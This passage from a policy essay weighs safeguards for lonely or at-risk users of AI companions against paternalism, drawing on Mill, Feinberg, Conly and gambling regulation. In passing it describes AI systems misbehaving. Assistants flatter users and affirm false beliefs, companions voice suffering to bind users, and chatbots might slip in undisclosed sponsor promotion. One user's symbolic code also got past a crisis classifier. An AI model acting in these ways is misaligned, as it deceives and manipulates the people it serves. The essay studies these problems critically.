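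How a company made the change seemed to matter. Suicidal expression immediately rose more, by a factor of 1.46 in the odds, when the company removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on. Loneliness rose more, by a factor of 1.49, when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because the researchers included most cases only if users had reacted badly. Upset people may also post more, and the classifiers may mistake grief over a companion that has "died" for suicidal thoughts. More importantly, two weeks of posts can't show how much harm a safety change prevented. The study is good evidence that these changes distress some users, but not that companies should avoid making them.

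Other research suggests that the most attached users suffer most. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users called their companions "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized," according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). Several users described Character.AI's later ban on minors as "absolute hell." *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of posts about Replika's change with posts about GPT-5's arrival. Both changes upset people, but the Replika posts expressed more sadness and loss. On both services, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

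A safeguard that suddenly made a companion colder toward its most attached users could therefore do the most harm to the people it was meant to protect. In the first example, the targeted safeguard reached 70 vulnerable users and prevented about one case of distress. If the change distressed two of them, the safeguard would cause more distress than it prevented.

The distress may be temporary, however, while an agreeable companion could go on doing harm for years. New users also won't miss a feature they never had. These are reasons to make changes carefully. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached people. Companies could also let users export their conversations or say goodbye. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few expectations or requirements to do any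 of this.

If only some apps have safeguards, users may move to apps without them and lose that protection. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, many of whom tried to recreate their companions elsewhere when it shut down.

### Combining the two

Companies can protect all users by making an assistant less sycophantic, and also provide more help when a conversation shows that someone needs it. OpenAI took roughly this approach in October 2025. It trained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress and avoid affirming delusions, and it also expanded access to helplines and sent sensitive conversations to safer models.

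The universal safeguard doesn't require a company to know who is lonely, and it covers people who hide their distress. It should also be fairly safe. Rose thought that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoking, needed less proof of safety than adding something new, such as a drug. Training an assistant to stop endorsing false beliefs is closer to removing an exposure, provided that the assistant stays kind. Monitoring or interrupting users is closer to adding something new, and companies should test it more carefully.

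The additional help can depend on what someone says instead of a permanent label. If a person mentions wanting to disappear, the assistant could ask directly about suicide, then give a helpline or offer to contact someone if the answer is worrying. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that hospital staff assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and treat the problems they find, without first sorting patients by predicted risk.

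Asking first also makes detection more reliable, because crises are more common among people who have raised the subject. If 1 in 20 of them were in crisis, about 83% of flags from the detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct. Its specificity would probably be lower in this group, since people who are sad but safe are harder to distinguish from people in danger. At 90% specificity, only about 32% of its flags would be correct, which is enough to justify a follow-up question but not a drastic response.

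Even a mild safeguard can disrupt a conversation. Some ChatGPT users complained that switching sensitive conversations to another model interrupted them and took away the model they preferred for emotional support. Improving the model they are already talking to may be less jarring.

Ash combines a conversational model trained to respond to risk with a separate classifier. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the classifier had missed a risk of suicide or self-harm. The conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The audit could have overlooked other cases, since clinicians mostly reviewed conversations that another language model had flagged. In the random sample of 600 conversations, Ash had offered resources in all six that involved risk. However, the data from Stamatis and colleagues are also consistent with failures in up to 0.5%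 of all conversations, which is half the 1% that involved risk.

Two layers of protection help most when they miss different people. If each misses 10% of crises and their errors are independent, only 1% of crises will get past both. But indirect language could cause both to miss the same crisis. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colors showed how close they were to acting. When the user later referred only to the code, the classifier did not trigger. A user like that depends on how well the assistant ordinarily interprets messages and replies to them.

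## When does extra protection for some adults become paternalism?

A safeguard that prevents harm can still be wrong if it overrides an adult's decision about their own life. This concern applies strongly to restrictions aimed at lonely adults, who have as much right as anyone to decide what company they keep, but only weakly to making an assistant more honest with everyone. For safeguards that fall between these cases, much depends on whether users know what they are choosing and can turn the protection off.

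### Mill, Feinberg and the damaged bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill doesn't extend this principle to children. One of his reasons is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders, whose general assumptions may not fit the case. He does allow others to reason with an adult, plead with them and even press unwanted advice on them, as long as the adult makes the final decision. By this standard, an assistant may remind adults to take a break but may not lock them out for their own good.

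The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. Soft paternalists accept such interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear whether he knew of the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew of the danger.

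The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft view in detail. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought the criminal law should leave a self-harming choice alone if it is "voluntary enough". Coercion, a mistake about an important fact, bad reasoning, haste or an emotional state that hinders clear thinking can all make a choice less voluntary. The standard is higher when the possible harm is larger or more permanent, so a decision to stop taking medication has to be more voluntary than a decision to stay up late.

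If young people knowingly choose to smoke, a soft paternalist has no reason to stop them just because they will probably regret it later. The same would apply to a man who might one day regret spending his thirties with a chatbot.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and he accepted milder measures such as taxing cigarettes to discourage smoking. A company that changes its own product has much less power over people than a government that can imprison them, but it can still treat its users paternalistically.

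### Is a lonely person's choice voluntary?

Loneliness does not make someone incompetent. A lonely woman can understand what an AI companion is, compare it with the alternatives and decide that she wants one. Her alternatives may be poor, but that doesn't justify taking the companion away when she could be offered better ones. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies a similar principle to decisions in general. It presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they can't.

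There is more reason to doubt that she knows what she is getting. Mill's principle covers people who give "free, voluntary, and undeceived" consent, and someone who takes flattery for an honest opinion is mistaken about an important fact. People often made this mistake in the experiments on debugging and political opinions. In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2024) argues that people's autonomy is at risk when they don't know they are talking to an AI. But someone can know that a companion is an AI without knowing that it is biased in their favor.

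All of this also applies to people who aren't lonely, so the best soft-paternalist argument supports telling all users about sycophancy, or reducing it for all of them, more than restricting lonely people.

Compulsion could also make a choice less voluntary. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason not to assume that companions are inherently addictive, though using an assigned chatbot for three weeks may be very different from spending two years with one that a person chose and named.

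Some design features interfere with free choice more directly. A companion that expresses fear or suffering can make its user feel obliged to look after it, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that developers avoid such expressions unless a clear benefit outweighs the harm. This rule makes it easier for users to leave if they want to, so even Mill could accept it.

Someone in acute psychosis who is certain that a chatbot is passing on messages from a dead brother may be unable to consider that it isn't. A soft paternalist could then accept an assistant that drops the role-play, declines to confirm the messages and urges the person to get help, even if they object. But many people with a psychotic illness can make most of their own decisions, and a company can't diagnose anyone. This reasoning therefore justifies stepping in during a particular conversation, but not permanently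 restricting everyone with a diagnosis.

### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, defends hard paternalism. She begins with a man about to drink antifreeze that he has mistaken for a sports drink. Nearly everyone would grab his arm, even if he refused to believe a warning. Conly argues that many ordinary choices are similar, because people reason badly in ways that information doesn't correct. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous but may not fully appreciate the danger. She finds no clear line between being informed and being uninformed, or between discouraging something and preventing it. She concludes that governments should weigh the benefits of each intervention against its drawbacks, and she would ban cigarettes.

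Conly's argument applies quite well to chatbots. A user who reads a notice that his AI companion tends to agree with him might end up in the state she describes, where he "sort of" knows this but still feels that the companion is right about his brother.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers gentler methods to coercion. In a review quoted in The Dish's *The Nanny State's #1 Fan* (2013), he argues that coercion is blunt and people's tastes and situations differ greatly, so weighing all the benefits and drawbacks will usually favor preserving choice. This seems especially true of AI companions, which appear to comfort some people and harm others.

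Gerald Dworkin's review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* raises two deeper problems. First, it is odd to punish people for being imprudent, since they have wronged nobody. Conly would avoid this by acting against manufacturers instead of smokers, and any realistic law on chatbots would also target the manufacturers. Dworkin agrees that this is better, but it leads to the second problem, which is that a manufacturer can still ask why it should be punished for supplying adults with something they want.

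He also argues that deciding for oneself is part of what makes a life good, not merely one benefit to weigh against others. People often rank other things above their health. Some cancer patients, for example, refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Similarly, a lonely man might prefer a companion's affection to a wider circle of acquaintances who bore him. Conly wants to help people achieve their own goals, but to help this man achieve his, an official would have to know how much each of these matters to him.

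These replies support a strong presumption against coercion, but not an absolute rule. Arneson points out that interference can be slight while the harm it prevents is enormous. A seat belt law and a theocracy both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat belt law interferes far less. A user's reluctance to answer a brief question about suicide is, by itself, a weak objection to asking it.

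Conly's argument also gives little support to special rules for lonely adults. She stresses that poor reasoning is a general human problem and that it gives no group a right to rule another. A law based on her argument would limit flattery for everyone.

### Protecting people who err at little cost to others

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose a test that even people wary of paternalism might accept. A rule is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little or nothing. In their framework, a rule is worthwhile if

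pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost of implementing the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits. If we ignore I and ΔΠ, B must be more than (1 − p)/p times C. If a tenth of users make the mistake, B must be more than nine times C, and if one in a hundred does, it must be more than 99 times C.

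Break reminders put little burden on users because they take only a few seconds to dismiss. It is less certain whether they help anyone. A reminder is probably worthwhile if it gets even a few people to bed earlier, but regulators shouldn't treat it as a substitute for a safeguard that works.

A fixed usage cap is worse. Two hours a day might be plenty for most people but far too little for a housebound man who talks only to his AI companion all afternoon. The deactivation trial also suggested that hours of use are a poor sign of error. A cap that users set for themselves, or can lift when they want, has much smaller drawbacks. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyzes what users write about sycophancy, reports that some ask for usage caps.

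Reducing validation by default could be justified or paternalistic, depending on what the developer removes. Well-informed users lose little when an assistant stops endorsing false beliefs, although they may find it less pleasant. They lose more if it stops being kind, and there is little evidence that kindness itself does harm. Some users in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* want a visible choice of modes, which would reduce the loss further.

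A ban on romantic personas would probably do more harm than good. Most people don't want an AI partner, so the ban should be judged by its effects on those who do. If a tenth of them are making a mistake, the ban has to help each of those people more than nine times as much as it hurts each contented user. Nobody has shown a benefit that large, and the distress that follows when companies remove romantic features suggests that a ban would do serious harm.

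Rules about selling can be less paternalistic. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes banning undisclosed promotional content in emotional conversations with chatbots. This would stop a companion from recommending a sponsor's antidepressant or dating app as if it were a friend's advice. The ban would restrict the company without taking away anything users are likely to want.

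A test like this depends on who applies it. A post on Overcoming Bias says that a government run by angels should sometimes be paternalistic, but criticizes Camerer and colleagues for paying too little attention to how laws are made. For example, a large AI company might support costly rules on AI companions because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them.

### Which adults are vulnerable?

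In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special duties to people who depend on our actions and choices, even if we never promised them anything. On this view, a company that lets someone come to rely on an AI companion every night acquires responsibilities toward that person, which might include giving notice before changing the companion.

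*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should have duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser, who must put the client's interests first. An agent with such duties might act against what the user says they want, so the paper says it should advise without becoming a moral authority. That works in many cases. A good lawyer, for example, tells a client that a lawsuit is foolish and then lets the client decide.

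The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to treating whole groups as vulnerable. She describes vulnerability in layers, which depend on circumstances and can be added or removed. A widower might be vulnerable to a flattering companion because he lives alone, has just quarreled with his son and cannot sleep. If he and his son make up, he loses one layer of vulnerability, though he is still a widower. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) similarly treats the vulnerability of chatbot users as arising from a situation rather than as a stable trait. It warns that overly restrictive replies can lead people to leave or find ways around the restrictions, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care.

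The legal theorist Martha Fineman goes further and argues that everyone is vulnerable, because anyone can fall ill, lose a job or be bereaved. She concludes that the state should build institutions that make everyone more resilient. Her view avoids stigma and supports universal safeguards. But calling everyone vulnerable doesn't help a crisis service decide whom to call first. Luna's layers seem more useful for that, while Fineman's view seems more useful for deciding how an assistant should treat people by default.

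European consumer law has faced the same disagreement. It usually judges a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. A 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices gives extra protection to identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Natali Helberger and other legal scholars have since argued that digital markets make practically everyone vulnerable, because companies can watch how people behave and change what they show them. An assistant that remembers a user's worries and adapts to them is a good example of this. The EU AI Act nevertheless kept a list of protected characteristics and circumstances.

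### Stigma, discrimination and private chats

Labeling a group as vulnerable can harm the people it is meant to help. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* suggests that neurodiverse people and teenagers with little experience of relationships may be easier to manipulate emotionally. This may be true of some of them, but a product that gave every autistic adult a more guarded companion would treat autism as a deficiency. Many autistic adults understand manipulation well, sometimes from painful experience.

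A company could judge users individually instead, but it would then have to infer their mental health from private conversations. European data protection law generally prohibits using health data without explicit consent or another specific justification. An inferred label such as "probably depressed" could count as health data even if the user never mentioned depression. If the wrong people saw the label, it could embarrass the user or affect their job. People who knew about such labels might also be less willing to confide in the assistant.

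How serious these objections are depends on what the company does with the inference. An assistant that notices grief in a message and replies gently has to interpret the message, but it doesn't have to store a label about the user. Offering someone a helpline is less discriminatory than removing a feature, because they can decline the offer. The objections are strongest against a lasting risk score that the user cannot see or challenge.

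*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, from early 2026, argues that one-size-fits-all safeguards are ineffective because risk depends on the user and the context. It also calls for non-judgmental ways of assessing chatbots that respect people's autonomy. Safeguards can vary without labeling users, since an assistant can respond to the current conversation instead.

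### What users value

People often give ordinary reasons for using AI companions. In a survey of 404 regular users described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing, ahead of passing the time, reducing stress and looking for companionship. According to the report, supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but companions might weaken it by creating emotional dependence.

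*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that users had strategies for steering their AI companions. Their relationships also depended on what the platform allowed and on updates to the model. To these users, an unannounced safety change could feel like outside interference in a relationship they had worked on. But the study mostly covers people who stayed, so we can't use it to estimate how many others left unhappy.

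Some disabled people have particular reasons to value a chatbot, such as being able to type slowly, stop halfway through a sentence or ask the same question five times without making anyone impatient. In a 2024 study by JiWoong Jang and colleagues, 11 autistic workers strongly preferred a chatbot to a person working with the researchers for advice on communication at work. But a specialist who supports autistic job seekers thought some of its advice was questionable.

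That study shows why users' accounts matter but can't settle every question. The workers were the best judges of whether the chatbot was easier to talk to, but not necessarily of whether its advice would work on their colleagues. The same goes for Lonnie DiNello, the severely depressed woman whose AI companions changed her life, according to her local newspaper. Her experience can't prove what caused her recovery, but a regulator who ignored it would leave out a large part of the evidence on benefits.

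### Is it paternalistic to reduce sycophancy?

Reducing an assistant's sycophancy mostly corrects a defect, like fixing a bathroom scale that always reads five pounds light, and takes away little choice. Users never chose how much their assistant agrees with them, and many don't notice it. But if people enjoy flattery, a company that reduces it could still seem to be imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

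Some default is also unavoidable. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein makes this point about websites, whose design always influences people. He thinks such influences should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A company could apply this standard by showing users two replies, telling them which was sycophantic, and asking which they would want in future. Most people probably don't want to adjust a flattery setting before every conversation, and Sunstein argues that respecting a wish not to choose isn't paternalistic.

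Companies can also reduce sycophancy for reasons other than the user's good. When an assistant tells a man that he needn't apologize to his sister-in-law, the advice affects her too. If a company changes that reply partly for her sake, it is not acting only to benefit him, so the change does not meet the third condition for paternalism.

Flattery can in fact be the more paternalistic option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts lying and withholding information that a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference. An assistant that leaves out a correction to spare someone's feelings resembles a doctor who hides a diagnosis. (If the aim is to keep the person subscribed, it isn't even paternalism, because it is for the company's benefit.)

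The reply about defects fails when someone knowingly asks for flattery. Suppose a woman writes, "I know I was probably wrong, but tonight just tell me I was right." She is not deceived, and an assistant that gives her a balanced assessment is not correcting a fault. If the company forbids the comforting answer purely for her own good, it is being paternalistic, but only mildly, because she can phone a friend or use another chatbot. After an ordinary quarrel, the assistant should usually just comfort her.

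Her consent has limits, though. If she turns on a flattering mode in March and asks in June whether to leave her job, she may have forgotten the setting and mistake the answer for an honest opinion. The assistant could remind her that the mode is on. She may also want praise without wanting false information. The political experiments suggest that a flattering mode could keep most of what she likes while giving accurate information.

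If she asks the assistant to agree that she can stop taking lithium, Feinberg's standard becomes much stricter. The possible harm is serious, and mania can impair the judgment that a voluntary request requires. The assistant should decline to agree and explain why, even if she chose the flattering mode.

### Lessons from gambling

Governments already protect some adults from a legal product that most people use without serious trouble. British gamblers can sign up to GAMSTOP, which blocks them from all licensed online gambling sites for at least six months. They can't cancel during that time. This is compatible with Feinberg's view, because he allowed people to bind their future selves voluntarily. A similar scheme for chatbots might let someone lock the romantic features of every companion app for six months.

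Self-exclusion helps some people, but others get around it. In a Swedish survey published by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Henzel in 2020, 38% of people who had excluded themselves through the national scheme said they had gambled anyway. A chatbot scheme would probably be easier to get around, since people can run open models on their own computers or ask a general assistant to play a lover.

Limits are less intrusive, but they may do little if people can set them at any level. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues reported a randomized trial in 2019 that prompted some of 4,328 online slot gamblers in Finland to set a deposit limit. The prompts led more people to set limits but had no detectable effect on how much money they lost. A sensible default limit that users can change could work better, because people tend to leave defaults alone. This would be an argument for giving chatbots moderate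 default settings instead of adding another menu.

Britain also treats some adults differently without asking them. Since 2025, the maximum stake on online slots has been £5 a spin, but £2 for people aged 18 to 24. Gambling companies must also check for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. The lower stake is hard paternalism toward young adults, but it carries little stigma because it applies to everyone of that age and doesn't involve judging anyone's mind.

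The deposit checks are harder to copy for chatbots. They start from a sum of money and use public records, but chatbot use has no equivalent sum, and there is no public record of loneliness. An hour with a companion chatbot may leave one person worse off and be the best part of another's day. To find out which, a company would have to read the conversations closely or ask the user.
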